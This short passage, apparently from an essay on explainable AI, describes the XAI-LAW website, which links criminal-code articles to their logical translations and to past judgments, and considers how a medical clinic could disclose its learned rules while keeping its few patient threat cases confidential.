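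The *XAI-LAW* website offers a partial model. It shows each article of the criminal code beside its translation into logic and groups past judgments under the articles they concern, so a reader can trace a learned rule back to the decisions behind it.

A medical clinic cannot be quite so open, because its cases contain patients' secrets. It has only three threats against identifiable victims on file, so even a short description might reveal who the patients were. The clinic could publish the rules, the reasons and the number of verdicts behind each one, and let an outside ethics committee inspect the full record in confidence.
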